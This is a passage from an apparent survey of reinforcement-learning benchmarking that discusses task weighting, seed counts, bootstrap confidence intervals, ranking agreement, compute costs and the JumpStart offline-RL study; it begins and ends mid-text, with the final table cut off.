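An average also depends on how much each task counts. Most benchmarks weight all tasks equally, which favours whichever algorithm does best on the most common kind of task. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, propose taking the weights from a two-player game. One player divides its stake among the algorithms and wants a high score. The other divides its stake among the tasks and wants to keep that score low. If $S_{ij}$ is the score of algorithm $i$ on task $j$, the stakes $p$ and $q$ solve

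$$\max_{p}\ \min_{q}\ \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, S_{ij}\, q_j$$

where each player's stakes sum to 1. Algorithm $i$ then gets the weighted average $\sum_j q_j S_{ij}$. If the game has several solutions, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one that spreads the stakes most evenly.

The main benefit is that adding a duplicate task changes nothing. Suppose algorithm X scores 1.0 on task A and 0.2 on task B, while Y scores 0.4 and 0.6.

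| Tasks and weights | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| A, a copy of A, and B, equal weights | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| A and B, game weights (0.4 and 0.6) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| A, a copy of A, and B, game weights (0.2, 0.2 and 0.6) | 0.52 | 0.52 |

With equal weights, adding the copy of A widens X's lead from 0.10 to 0.27. In the game, A and its copy share the weight that A had alone.

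Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place with the best algorithms. The researchers conclude that algorithms looked better than humans on average because the suite contains many games that suit algorithms. The tie is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every agent that the first player gives any weight at the solution of the game gets the same final score, so ties at the top are common.

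The method's result can also depend on very few tasks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises this objection and adds that the user cannot give an important task more weight. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that their method takes control away from the user, and show that a slight change in the scores can make the weights jump.

### Five algorithms and 100 runs per game

Each score depends on the random seeds. Agarwal and colleagues measured the size of this effect on Atari 100k, a benchmark with 26 games and only 100,000 decisions of training. Most earlier papers on the benchmark had used three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small samples of these runs to see what other papers might have reported.

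The median scores varied so much between samples that published numbers were often far from their expected values. DER, the retuned version of Rainbow, had a lower published median than another algorithm, OTR, but the larger set of runs suggests that DER may be better. The median is also biased when there are few runs. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03 points, more than a third of SPR's average lead over the algorithm DrQ.

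They also checked how many runs it takes to detect an improvement of known size, by comparing SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised artificially. With the median, they needed 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. The IQM needed fewer runs because it varies less from sample to sample.

Some of the published progress came from a change in scoring. The paper on the CURL algorithm reported the highest of ten evaluations during training, whereas DER's score came from the end of training. DER does far better than CURL when both are scored by CURL's rule. Picking the highest of several evaluations inflates a score, just as picking the best of several hyperparameter configurations does, and running more seeds doesn't remove this bias.

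### Bootstrap intervals

Agarwal and colleagues recommend that every average come with a confidence interval. A method for producing 95% intervals is reliable if, over many repetitions of the whole experiment, about 95% of its intervals contain the true value. They use the stratified bootstrap, which imitates new experiments by reusing the runs already made:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as there were originally, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
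2. Calculate the IQM, or any other average, from the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions.
4. Sort the results and report the range that contains the middle 95%.

They tested the method on DER, using 200 runs per game as the ground truth. The intervals for the median and the IQM were reliable with about ten or more runs per game, but too narrow with three.

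Three runs are too few for a reliable interval on a single task, because the interval can't extend beyond the lowest and highest scores. If scores are distributed symmetrically, all three fall on the same side of the true average in a quarter of experiments, and the interval misses it. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true average at most 75% of the time. An interval for the average over 26 games is more reliable because errors on different games partly cancel, but intervals for single games often needed more than 30 runs.

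*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example where even ten runs mislead. On Puddle World, a small navigation task, about 5% of DQN's runs end very badly. The chance that a sample contains none of these runs is:

| Runs | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing no bad run | 86% | 77% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |

A bootstrap only resamples existing runs, so if the sample includes no bad runs, the average comes out too high and the interval too narrow. Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that 30 can be too few if the scores are very skewed.

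The safe-reinforcement-learning benchmark *CRAX* shows the same problem on simulated robots. Its developers trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on eight environments. The 95% interval was typically about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two environments, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. On the hardest environments, it was still about ±30% of the mean with 20 seeds, because the agent sometimes failed to learn anything useful.

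All these intervals cover only the variation between random seeds. They leave out the choice of configuration, which Omi and colleagues found to be a larger source of variation, and they treat the suite as fixed. Agarwal and colleagues drew the games as well as the runs at random, to estimate how an algorithm would do on a different set of similar games, and the intervals became much wider. Even those intervals assume that the suite resembles a random sample of tasks, which few suites do.

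### A simulation with 334,000 runs per pair

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) tested bootstrap intervals on a much larger scale in their ICML position paper, *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 environments, about 37 million runs in total. This was possible because the tasks are tiny. Six are classic control problems, such as CartPole, Mountain Car and a pinball game. The other eight are chains and grids of squares, each in one version with predictable moves and one with random moves. The algorithms are PPO, a natural actor-critic method, and two versions each of actor-critic, Q-learning and SARSA.

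With so many runs, Jordan and colleagues could treat each pair's average as its true value. They then drew 1,000 simulated experiments at each of six sizes: 10, 25, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 seeds per pair. For each one, they calculated 95% bootstrap intervals for all eight algorithms and checked whether these contained the true scores.

An algorithm's overall score was a weighted mean of its normalised scores. Each algorithm's scores were normalised against all eight algorithms in turn, so that the choice of reference would not favour any of them. One set of results gave equal weight to every environment and reference. The other used the game of Balduzzi and colleagues, with the second player choosing the references as well as the environments.

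| | Equal weights | Game-based weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average width of the intervals with 100 seeds | 0.150 | 0.183 |
| Seeds needed for the stated 95% reliability | more than 100 | more than 10 |

With equal weights, the intervals missed the true value too often unless each pair had more than about 100 seeds. (This threshold is from the text; the caption of the corresponding graph gives 50.) Game-based weights produced reliable intervals with far fewer seeds, but only because the intervals were so wide that they separated hardly any algorithms.

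The game widens the intervals because its weights depend on the scores, so errors in the scores also shift the weights. At 100 seeds, the intervals are 22% wider than with equal weights. Widths usually shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the equal-weight intervals would take about 50% more seeds.

Even the equal-weight intervals are wide for scores that mostly lie between 0 and 1. By the same square-root rule, narrowing them from 0.15 to 0.05 would take nine times as many seeds, or 900 per pair.

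Jordan and colleagues also counted how many algorithms could still be the best, meaning that their intervals overlapped with the leader's. They repeated the count with different sets of algorithms and environments. Using more environments left fewer candidates, because errors on separate environments partly cancel in the average. The number of candidates usually rose when they compared more algorithms, since more of them scored close to the leader. Three algorithms with clearly different scores were much easier to order than the three best, whose scores were close together.

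No algorithm was best everywhere, and finding the overall winner could take hundreds or thousands of seeds. Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should make weaker claims about rankings and put more effort into experiments that explain how an algorithm works.

### Ten seeds or a hundred

Agarwal and colleagues found that ten runs per game were enough for reliable confidence intervals, while Jordan and colleagues warn against trusting bootstrap intervals from fewer than 100 runs. The two results are compatible because the tests differed in several ways.

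Agarwal and colleagues checked the intervals for one tuned algorithm on Atari games, whereas Jordan and colleagues required all eight intervals to be right at once. Three of Jordan and colleagues' algorithms also used a random step size, which probably made their runs vary more than those of a tuned algorithm. Jordan and colleagues used the mean so that rare failures would count, while Agarwal and colleagues prefer the IQM. The choice of average can't explain the whole difference in their results, because intervals for the mean also worked well on Atari with five to ten runs.

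The correction for multiple comparisons may have made the bootstrap intervals harder to estimate. To keep the total error at 5%, Jordan and colleagues allowed each interval an error of only 0.05/112, or about 0.04%. They drew 10,000 bootstrap samples, so if the error is split evenly, only about two samples lie beyond each end of the interval. Such extreme values are hard to estimate from ten or 25 runs. But a milder correction, which divided 0.05 by the number of algorithms alone, produced even more misses, so the correction is not their main cause.

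The simulation has other limits. All 14 tasks are small, and eight of them come in near-identical pairs. The main results use only one bootstrap method. Jordan and colleagues also tried intervals from the t-distribution, which allows for the extra uncertainty of small samples, but these were much wider, so separating the algorithms would have required even more seeds. Nobody has done 334,000 runs per game on Atari, so the threshold of 100 seeds may not hold there.

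Still, the simulation weakens one part of Agarwal and colleagues' advice. They present their tools as practical with three to ten runs per task, but the simulation shows that intervals from so few runs can understate the uncertainty. On a new suite, it is safer to treat such an interval as a lower limit on the uncertainty, especially if some runs fail badly.

Publishing an interval is still better than a bare average, and releasing every run lets others repeat the analysis with a better method. Both groups also find that three to five seeds are too few to rank algorithms with similar scores. SLM Lab uses four seeds per score, so its results can rank algorithms only when the gap is large, as with PPO's lead over A2C on Humanoid.

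### How closely two rankings agree

To see whether more seeds or a different average changed a ranking, researchers often use Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of algorithms and asks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}$$

Here $n$ is the number of algorithms. The term $c_{ij}$ is 1 if both rankings put algorithms $i$ and $j$ in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking ties them. Identical rankings without ties give a tau of 1, and reversed rankings give −1.

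In the earlier example with eight tasks, the algorithms are in the order X, Z, Y when ranked by mean, Y, Z, X when ranked by median, and Z, Y, X when ranked by IQM. The mean and the median order all three pairs differently, so their tau is −1. The median and the IQM order two pairs the same way and one differently, so their tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

Without ties, tau equals 1 minus twice the share of reversed pairs, so a tau of 0.6 means that one pair in five is reversed. A swap at the top counts the same as a swap at the bottom. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs, so two rankings that differ only in the order of the top two algorithms have a tau of 0.96, even though their winners differ. Readers who mainly care about the best algorithm therefore also need to know how often the winner changes.

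Tau also ignores the size of the gap between scores, so SAC's three-point lead over PPO on Hopper in 2019 counts as much as a lead of thousands. If the researcher records such a near-tie as a tie, even identical rankings can have a tau below 1. For example, if two rankings of three algorithms both have the same two algorithms tied for first, their tau is only 0.67.

### Reporting a ranking with ties

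A table that ranks the algorithms hides these near-ties. Researchers often look for them by checking whether two confidence intervals overlap, but this is too strict a test for a difference. If the runs are independent and each average has a standard error of 1, the two 95% intervals stop overlapping when the averages are 3.92 apart, whereas a 95% interval for the difference already excludes zero at a gap of 2.77. Jordan and colleagues required separate intervals, so they may have counted too many algorithms as possible winners.

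Agarwal et al. and Patterson et al. both recommend reporting an interval for the difference between two algorithms. The interval is narrower if both algorithms face the same random starting positions, because luck that affects both equally cancels out. It also shows the size of the lead, so readers can judge whether it matters.

With many algorithms, some differences will look real by chance. Eight algorithms make 28 pairs, and if the tests were independent, 28 tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference 76% of the time. Dividing the 5% level by 28 keeps that chance to at most 5%, but widens every confidence interval.

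Researchers can save runs by deciding how many they need as results come in. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which researchers train each algorithm a few times, compare the scores, and add runs only where the result is still unclear. The test corrects for comparing several algorithms and for checking the results repeatedly. On HalfCheetah, five runs of each algorithm were enough to rank SAC above PPO. On Hopper, ten runs were enough to rank SAC above DDPG and TRPO, but 30, the maximum allowed, were not enough to separate SAC from PPO. The test works on one task at a time, and Mathieu and colleagues regard combining such comparisons over many games as an unsolved problem.

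The Hopper result gives SAC a range of ranks instead of a single one. It is first or second of the four. In general, an algorithm's best possible rank is one more than the number of algorithms that are clearly better, and its worst possible rank is the total minus the number that are clearly worse. Here is an invented example with four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Clearly better | Clearly worse | Possible ranks |
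|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | C, D | 1–2 |
| B | none | D | 1–3 |
| C | A | D | 2–3 |
| D | A, B, C | none | 4 |

A is clearly better than C, but B can't be distinguished from either. The ranges show this, whereas ranking A and B joint first would suggest that B is better than C, and a three-way tie would hide A's lead over C.

Statisticians already use such ranges for schools, hospitals and countries. In an example from *csranks* (2024), which describes a software package for computing them, the United Kingdom ranks 13th for its pupils' mathematics scores, with a 95% range from 7th to 23rd. The 95% confidence applies to that one country's rank. Readers of a benchmark table usually look at every row, so the ranges should all hold at once with 95% confidence. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) gives a method for computing such ranges.

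Researchers should not report two algorithms as equal just because the interval for the difference between them includes zero. With five runs per game on Atari 100k, the interval for SPR's lead over DrQ in median score ran from −0.09 to 0.18, so SPR could have been slightly worse or much better. To call two algorithms equal, a researcher needs an interval that lies entirely within a margin too small to matter, such as −0.01 to 0.01. That usually takes far more runs than finding a large difference.

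## Training length and computing cost

When two algorithms perform similarly, researchers need more seeds to tell them apart and more hyperparameter tuning to treat them equally. Both require more training runs. Researchers rarely have the computing time for all of them, so they usually drop algorithms or shorten the training, either of which can change the ranking.

### The cost formula

If every run takes about the same time, the cost of a benchmark is

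$$\text{hours} = A \times E \times (C \times S_{\text{tune}} + S_{\text{final}}) \times h$$

Here $A$ is the number of algorithms, $E$ the number of environments, and $C$ the number of configurations tried for each algorithm. $S_{\text{tune}}$ is the number of seeds per configuration during tuning, $S_{\text{final}}$ the number of new seeds for the final score, and $h$ the hours per run. When algorithms run at different speeds, the total computing time is the sum of each algorithm's time.

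SLM Lab runs PPO on Atari at 1,500 frames a second, so 10 million frames take 1.9 hours. DDQN+PER runs at 230 frames a second and needs 12.1 hours for the same number of frames. The table gives each algorithm's computing time on 57 games.

| Plan | Runs per game | PPO, GPU-hours | DDQN+PER, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning, 4 final seeds | 4 | 420 | 2,750 |
| No tuning, 100 final seeds | 100 | 10,600 | 68,800 |
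| 50 configurations with 1 seed, 4 final seeds | 54 | 5,700 | 37,200 |
| 50 configurations with 4 seeds, 4 final seeds | 204 | 21,500 | 140,400 |
| 50 configurations with 4 seeds, 100 final seeds | 300 | 31,700 | 206,500 |

The figure of 100 seeds comes from Jordan and colleagues' simulation, where intervals needed that many to be reliable. With 50 configurations and four seeds at each stage, the two algorithms together take about 162,000 GPU-hours, which is more than 18 years on one GPU or 67 days on 100. JumpStart used nearly a million GPU-hours, about six times as much.

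These figures assume that each run has its own GPU, that training speed is the same on every game, and that every configuration trains to the end on all 57 games. They exclude failed runs and evaluation time. Tuning on only five games would reduce PPO's 21,500 hours to about 2,300, but the chosen settings might work poorly on the other 52.

The first assumption matters most. SLM Lab's developers quote two to three hours for an Atari game, which probably covers all four seeds, although they don't say so. The command they give starts a whole trial, and according to SLM Lab's *GPU Training*, a trial of PPO on Qbert takes "a few hours". Four runs one after another would take 7.4 hours, which is longer than the six-hour limit that SLM Lab's *Remote Training* gives for GPU jobs. The four runs therefore seem to share one GPU. If so, PPO's four seeds on 57 games take between 114 and 171 GPU-hours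 instead of 420. DDQN+PER might gain less from sharing, because it spends more of its time on network updates.

### Dropping algorithms and frames

In early 2026, SLM Lab's developers skipped DDQN+PER on Atari as "not cost effective at 10M frames". They also left SAC out of their first MuJoCo runs because it required so much computation, then added it later with fewer frames. Both algorithms are off-policy. PPO leads the 2026 Atari table, but that table omits DDQN+PER, which had won 15 of 62 games in 2019.

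SAC stayed in the Atari benchmark with 2 million frames, against 10 million for PPO. SLM Lab's developers report about 320 frames a second for CrossQ, which they describe as 2.5 times faster than SAC, so SAC must run at about 128. Assuming similar hardware for all three, the choices looked like this:

| Rule | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Equal frames | 10 million frames, 1.9 hours | 10 million frames, 21.7 hours |
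| SLM Lab's choice | 10 million frames, 1.9 hours | 2 million frames, 4.3 hours |
| Equal time | 10 million frames, 1.9 hours | 0.85 million frames, 1.9 hours |

SAC was trained on a fifth as many frames as PPO and still took more than twice as long. Whether this was unfair to SAC depends on what the benchmark is meant to hold equal, such as frames or training time.

### Equal frames, equal time and equal computation

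A comparison with equal frames shows which algorithm learns more from the same experience, which matters most on a physical robot. A comparison with equal time shows which algorithm produces a good policy first, and the result depends on the hardware, the code and how many copies of the environment run in parallel. Equal computation means the same total work across all processors. An algorithm that runs on 16 machines for an hour takes only an hour but uses 16 machine-hours.

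SLM Lab's *Parallelizing Training*, an older tutorial, has an example of the difference between waiting time and processor time. One SAC run of 50 million frames on Humanoid would take a month, but with 16 processes training a shared network, it takes two days. The total processor time is about the same.

Tianshou's *Benchmark* gives running times, averaged over eight MuJoCo tasks, for several algorithms in one library. Each algorithm ran on one GPU and up to 48 processor cores.

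| Algorithm | Copies of the environment | Time for 1 million steps | Time spent collecting data | Time spent updating networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1 | 5.2 hours | 11% | 84% |
| TD3 | 1 | 3.3 hours | 11% | 82% |
| PPO | 64 | 24 minutes | 11% | 85% |
| A2C | 16 | 7 minutes | 63% | 28% |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 4 minutes | 85% | 2% |

Within 1 million steps, SAC reached a higher peak score than PPO on seven of nine tasks and tied on one, so it is clearly better when both train for the same number of steps. But in the 5.2 hours SAC takes, PPO could run 13 million steps, and the published scores don't show how well it would do after that many. However, if a computing centre charged for every reserved core, PPO's 24 minutes on 48 cores for 1 million steps would be billed as about 19 core-hours, while SAC's run might be billed as only about five.

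Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained PPO, SAC and the model-based TD-MPC2 on 18 control tasks with six seeds, and plotted the same runs against both steps and time. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer steps to do well, but PPO often needed less time. On a task where a robot finger spins an object, PPO was clearly behind when compared by steps but clearly ahead by time.

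PPO collected data from 2,048 copies of the environment at once, while SAC and TD-MPC2 used one copy each. Hamed and colleagues chose these set-ups because they are the usual ones, and describe parallel versions of SAC and TD-MPC2 as an obvious next step. The three programs also came from different codebases, and the time curves highlight the best of the six runs instead of the average. The result is good evidence of what a user gets from the standard programs, but weaker evidence that on-policy learning is inherently faster.

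### A faster form of SAC

*FLASHSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of parallel simulation with an off-policy algorithm. FlashSAC collects data from 1,024 copies of the environment and makes two network updates for every 1,024 new steps, whereas off-policy algorithms often make about one update per step. To learn enough from so few updates, it uses large batches and a network of 2.5 million weights, roughly five to ten times the usual size. Large networks tend to make this kind of training unstable, so the algorithm also limits the magnitude of its weights, features and gradients.

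Kim and colleagues compared FlashSAC with PPO on 25 robot tasks in GPU simulators, plotting scores against computing time on one graphics card. FlashSAC trained for 50 million steps and PPO for 200 million, and PPO's training used about three times as much computation. FlashSAC was only slightly better on 15 tasks with simple grippers and four-legged robots. On ten tasks with humanoids and many-jointed hands, it scored clearly higher and learned faster. A real humanoid robot walked stably on flat ground after about 20 minutes of training in simulation with FlashSAC and about three hours with PPO. For climbing stairs, training took four hours with FlashSAC and nearly 20 hours with PPO.

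These numbers imply that a step of FlashSAC takes only about a third longer than a step of PPO. In SLM Lab's Atari runs, a frame of SAC took nearly 12 times as long as a frame of PPO. The tasks and hardware are very different, but the gap suggests that SAC is slow largely because of how often it updates its networks, which a designer can change.

Kim and colleagues were testing their own algorithm, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. They did give FlashSAC one disadvantage by using nearly the same settings for it on every task, while the rival methods had task-specific tuning. But FlashSAC also differs from ordinary SAC in its network, exploration and optimised code, so its lead over PPO can't be attributed to off-policy learning alone.

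### Rankings that change with the amount of data

Even when every algorithm trains on the same number of frames, which one wins can depend on that number. In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, Korkmaz (2026) trained DQN and six of its descendants on Atari 100k, a benchmark with very short training runs. The dueling network splits each action value into the value of the state and the advantage of the action. C51, IQN and the similar QR-DQN belong to the family of algorithms that had produced the best results in 200-million-frame runs.

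| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | **0.230** | 0.292 | **0.076** |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 | **0.317** | 0.034 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

The 2016 dueling network has a median human-normalised score more than twice that of any other algorithm here. It ranks third by mean score, so its lead depends partly on the choice of average.

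Korkmaz argues that researchers compared their new low-data algorithms with the wrong baselines because they assumed that the best methods in long training would also be the best in short training. DrQ, for example, adds image augmentation to a dueling network. DrQ's inventors reported an 82% gain over DER, the retuned version of Rainbow, but did not compare DrQ with the plain dueling network. Korkmaz puts DrQ's gain over that network at 11%. Another group's reimplementation of DrQ scored lower than the plain network.

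The tuning may have favoured the dueling network. Korkmaz gave all the older algorithms the settings from the DrQ paper, which were chosen for an agent with a dueling network. C51 and IQN might have done better with their own settings.

Korkmaz also proves that such reversals are possible in a simplified setting, where the value estimates are weighted sums of $d$ features. The proof uses an existing result on regret, the total reward an agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret after $K$ episodes is about

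$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,\mathcal{I}K$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is an error that remains however much data the agent has, because the features can't represent the values exactly. A small model has fewer weights to learn, so its first term is small, but its remaining error is larger. Here are two invented models:

| Episodes | Small model ($d = 16$, $\mathcal{I} = 0.1$) | Large model ($d = 100$, $\mathcal{I} = 0.001$) |
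|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,600 | 10,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 416,000 | 110,000 |

The small model loses less reward up to about 46,000 episodes, and the large one loses less after that.

This result applies to linear models on the hardest tasks of a certain kind. It proves that the order can reverse, but it doesn't establish why dueling beats IQN on Atari. Korkmaz goes further and concludes that performance in long training carries no relevant information about performance in short training. That seems too strong, since plain DQN is last by all three measures in the table, and the algorithms derived from it became well known because they beat it in long training too.

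In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the results of reinforcement learning on language models change with the computing budget. They fitted each training method's score $R$ at budget $C$ with an S-shaped curve, $R(C) = R_0 + (A - R_0)/(1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B)$, where $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the budget that achieves half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Some design choices raised the ceiling, while others mainly changed how quickly training approached it, so a method that led at a small budget could fall behind at a large one. For a stable method, however, a curve fitted to the early part of a run predicted the later scores well, even in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Benchmark designers could try the same with games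 and robots, although many of those learning curves jump or collapse, which would make them harder to extrapolate.

### Sixteen algorithms and 830 processor-days

Few comparisons report how much computing each algorithm needed for training. Dizon-Paradis, Wormald and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Usage Evaluation of Discrete Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured time and memory as well as scores. They used bsuite, a set of 23 small environments that each test particular abilities, such as exploring or remembering. They trained 16 algorithms on all 468 variants of these environments, which produced 7,488 agents. The training took 830 CPU days, or 69 days on 12 machines.

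The 16 agents include DQN and A2C twice, once from the Tianshou library and once from bsuite's own code. The table gives scores out of 100 and average training times for some of the agents.

| Algorithm | Basic tasks | Exploration | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (bsuite) | 77 in 90 min | 0 in 285 min | 2 in 86 min |
| DQN (Tianshou) | 51 in 12 min | 0 in 549 min | 2 in 19 min |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 73 in 458 min | 33 in 2,902 min | 2 in 620 min |
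| Recurrent A2C | 51 in 47 min | 0 in 61 min | 50 in 21 min |
| PPO | 28 in 44 min | 3 in 804 min | 2 in 75 min |
| SAC | 50 in 43 min | 0 in 777 min | 2 in 39 min |

Bootstrapped DQN trains 20 networks on different samples of the data and explores where they disagree. It was the only algorithm to make much progress on the exploration tasks, and it used about a third of the study's entire computing time. Recurrent A2C, whose network can carry information from one step to the next, was the only algorithm to do well on the memory tasks, and it needed little computing time on them.

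Tianshou's DQN trained almost four times as fast as PPO on bsuite's basic tasks, but SLM Lab's DQN variants were about six times slower than PPO on Atari games. The two studies measured quite different work, because bsuite uses tiny networks and stops after a fixed number of episodes. Running times on one suite are therefore a poor guide to running times on another.

To limit the computing needed for so many agents, Dizon-Paradis and colleagues trained each one with a single seed and did no tuning for individual environments. Ten seeds per agent would have taken 8,300 CPU days, or nearly 23 years on one machine. The 20 or so variants of each environment partly compensate for using one seed, since one lucky run has little effect on the average. The lack of tuning is harder to justify, because the two versions of DQN, which also had different learning rates, are 26 points apart on the basic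 tasks.

### Atari on a graphics processor

A faster environment shortens each run. The usual Atari emulator runs on CPUs, so the computer must keep sending screens to the GPU and actions back. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 of the games in JAX, a programming library for GPUs, so that thousands of copies can run on the same chip as the agent.

PPO then finishes 100 million steps in under an hour on one A100, a powerful data-centre GPU. If the agent receives a list of objects and their positions instead of the screen, training takes less than 17 minutes. An hour for 100 million steps is almost 28,000 steps a second, compared with SLM Lab's 1,500. The speedup comes partly from the better GPU and partly from running 2,048 games at once instead of 16, which also changes how much data PPO gathers between updates.

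The simulator alone runs at least a million steps a second on each of the 15 games tested, while the fastest emulator in the comparison reaches at most 360,000. PPO trains at about 28,000 steps a second, so it must spend most of its training time running and updating the network.

A faster simulator therefore helps some algorithms much more than others. In Tianshou's timings, A2C spends 63% of its time collecting data, so an instantaneous simulator would cut its training time from seven minutes to under three. SAC spends only 11% of its time collecting data, so its training time would fall only from 5.2 hours to 4.6. If researchers adopt GPU simulators without redesigning their off-policy algorithms as Kim and colleagues did, comparisons by wall-clock time will favour on-policy algorithms even more.

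JAXtari's games also don't reproduce the originals bit for bit, and small differences in timing or collisions may remain. Delfosse and colleagues compared PPO's learning curves on 15 games, with three seeds, and found similar shapes and final scores of the same order of magnitude. That is close enough for many experiments, but not for comparing a JAXtari score with a published Atari score, because scores of the same order of magnitude can differ by far more than the 20% that might separate two algorithms. The collection lacks some of the standard 57 games and the original switches for difficulty and game mode. Researchers who use it need to retrain every algorithm they want to compare, though this takes much less computing time than before.

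### Five games instead of 57

Running fewer environments also reduces computing time. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2023) looked for the five Atari games whose scores best predict an algorithm's median score over all 57. They fitted a regression to the results of existing algorithms for each candidate subset and named the most predictive subset Atari-5. Its estimates are typically within about 10% of the true median. In the budget above, four seeds of PPO would take 37 GPU-hours on five games instead of 420 on all 57.

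An error of 10% is acceptable for a rough check of a new idea, but too large to separate two algorithms that differ by 5%. The regression also assumes that new algorithms will resemble the old ones. Atari-5 leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, the game where exploration bonuses helped most.

In *ARLBench*, Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) used a similar approach to choose environments for testing automatic tuning methods. They began with 21 environments, including the Atari-5 games, robots and grid worlds. They trained PPO, DQN and SAC on every environment each algorithm could handle, with 256 configurations per algorithm and ten seeds per configuration. For each algorithm, they then searched for the small subset of environments that best predicted how the configurations ranked on average over the full set.

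| Algorithm | Full set | Subset | Rank correlation with the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 21 | 5 | 0.95 |
| DQN | 13 | 5 | 0.92 |
| SAC | 8 | 4 | 0.94 |

Testing one tuning method, with 32 full training runs and ten seeds each, takes 937 GPU-hours on the subsets with Becktepe and colleagues' code. The full set would take about 2,280 GPU-hours with the same code and 8,163 with Stable Baselines3. Most of the saving over Stable Baselines3 on the full set therefore comes from faster code, and using the subsets saves roughly 1,340 GPU-hours.

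Finding the subsets took 32,588 GPU-hours, which is about as much computing time as the smaller suite saves over 24 tests. The search is worthwhile for a benchmark that many groups share, but a single group planning one comparison would use less computing time by running the full set.

The high correlations apply to configurations of the same algorithm and don't show that the subsets would rank different algorithms correctly. Each algorithm has its own subset, so average scores for PPO and SAC come from different tasks. The 256 configurations were spread across the whole search space and included many poor ones. Telling a poor configuration from a good one is easier than ordering the best few, so the correlation among the best few may be lower. Becktepe and colleagues add that an average over fewer environments varies more by chance, so some of the saved hours may be needed for extra seeds.

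## What 160,000 training runs show about rankings

Omi and colleagues had enough computing time to avoid most of these shortcuts. For JumpStart, published in September 2026, they trained 162,864 policies, trying about 200 configurations of each algorithm on each dataset. This took nearly a million GPU-hours, or about six per policy. With so many runs, they could simulate smaller studies by sampling from their own results, and count how often those studies would have ranked the algorithms differently.

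### Ten algorithms and 114 datasets

All the policies learn offline. There is one dataset for each of 57 Atari games, and another 57 for tasks with continuous actions, mostly robots. The ten algorithms make very different use of the rewards in the data:

| Algorithm | How it learns | Use of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning (BC) | copies the actions in the data | none |
| Filtered cloning (BCP) | copies only the episodes with the highest returns | to select episodes |
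| BCQ | picks the most valuable action among those that resemble the data | to learn values |
| CQL | learns action values, but lowers them for actions the data don't contain | to learn values |
| Decision Transformer (DT) | predicts the next action from recent steps and a requested return | as an input |
| IQL | learns values from the data's own actions, then copies the better actions more strongly | to learn values |
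| ReBRAC | trains an actor and a critic, with penalties for straying from the data | to learn values |
| ACT | copies short sequences of actions | none |
| VQ-BeT | turns action sequences into codes and predicts the codes | none |
| Diffusion Policy | refines random noise into a sequence of actions | none |

Only the first five ran on Atari. That makes 57 × 10 + 57 × 5 = 855 combinations of algorithm and dataset, with about 190 policies each.

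The team built one pipeline on d3rlpy, an existing library of offline algorithms, and adapted other published code for some methods. Every algorithm therefore has the same datasets, the same test and about the same number of trials, but the learning code is less uniform than SLM Lab's. The team tested each final policy for 100 episodes in the environment its data came from.

A search can be unfair if the best settings lie outside its ranges. Omi and colleagues checked for this by counting the configurations with at least one hyperparameter within 5% of the edge of its range. For nine algorithms, the share was about the same among the best tenth of configurations as among all configurations. The largest difference was 4.8 percentage points, for CQL, so the ranges were probably wide enough.

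### Imitation in the lead

ACT ranks first on the continuous tasks and filtered cloning ranks first on Atari, by both the interquartile mean (IQM) and the optimality gap. The leader varies across the five collections of continuous tasks. The last three columns are IQMs, where a score of 1 matches the average episode in the data.

| Collection | Datasets | Source of the data | Highest IQM | ACT | Filtered cloning | BCQ |
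|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (a robot walks through a maze) | 6 | a planner with a trained policy | ACT | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Kitchen (a robot arm uses appliances) | 3 | people | ACT | 2.13 | 1.69 | 0.16 |
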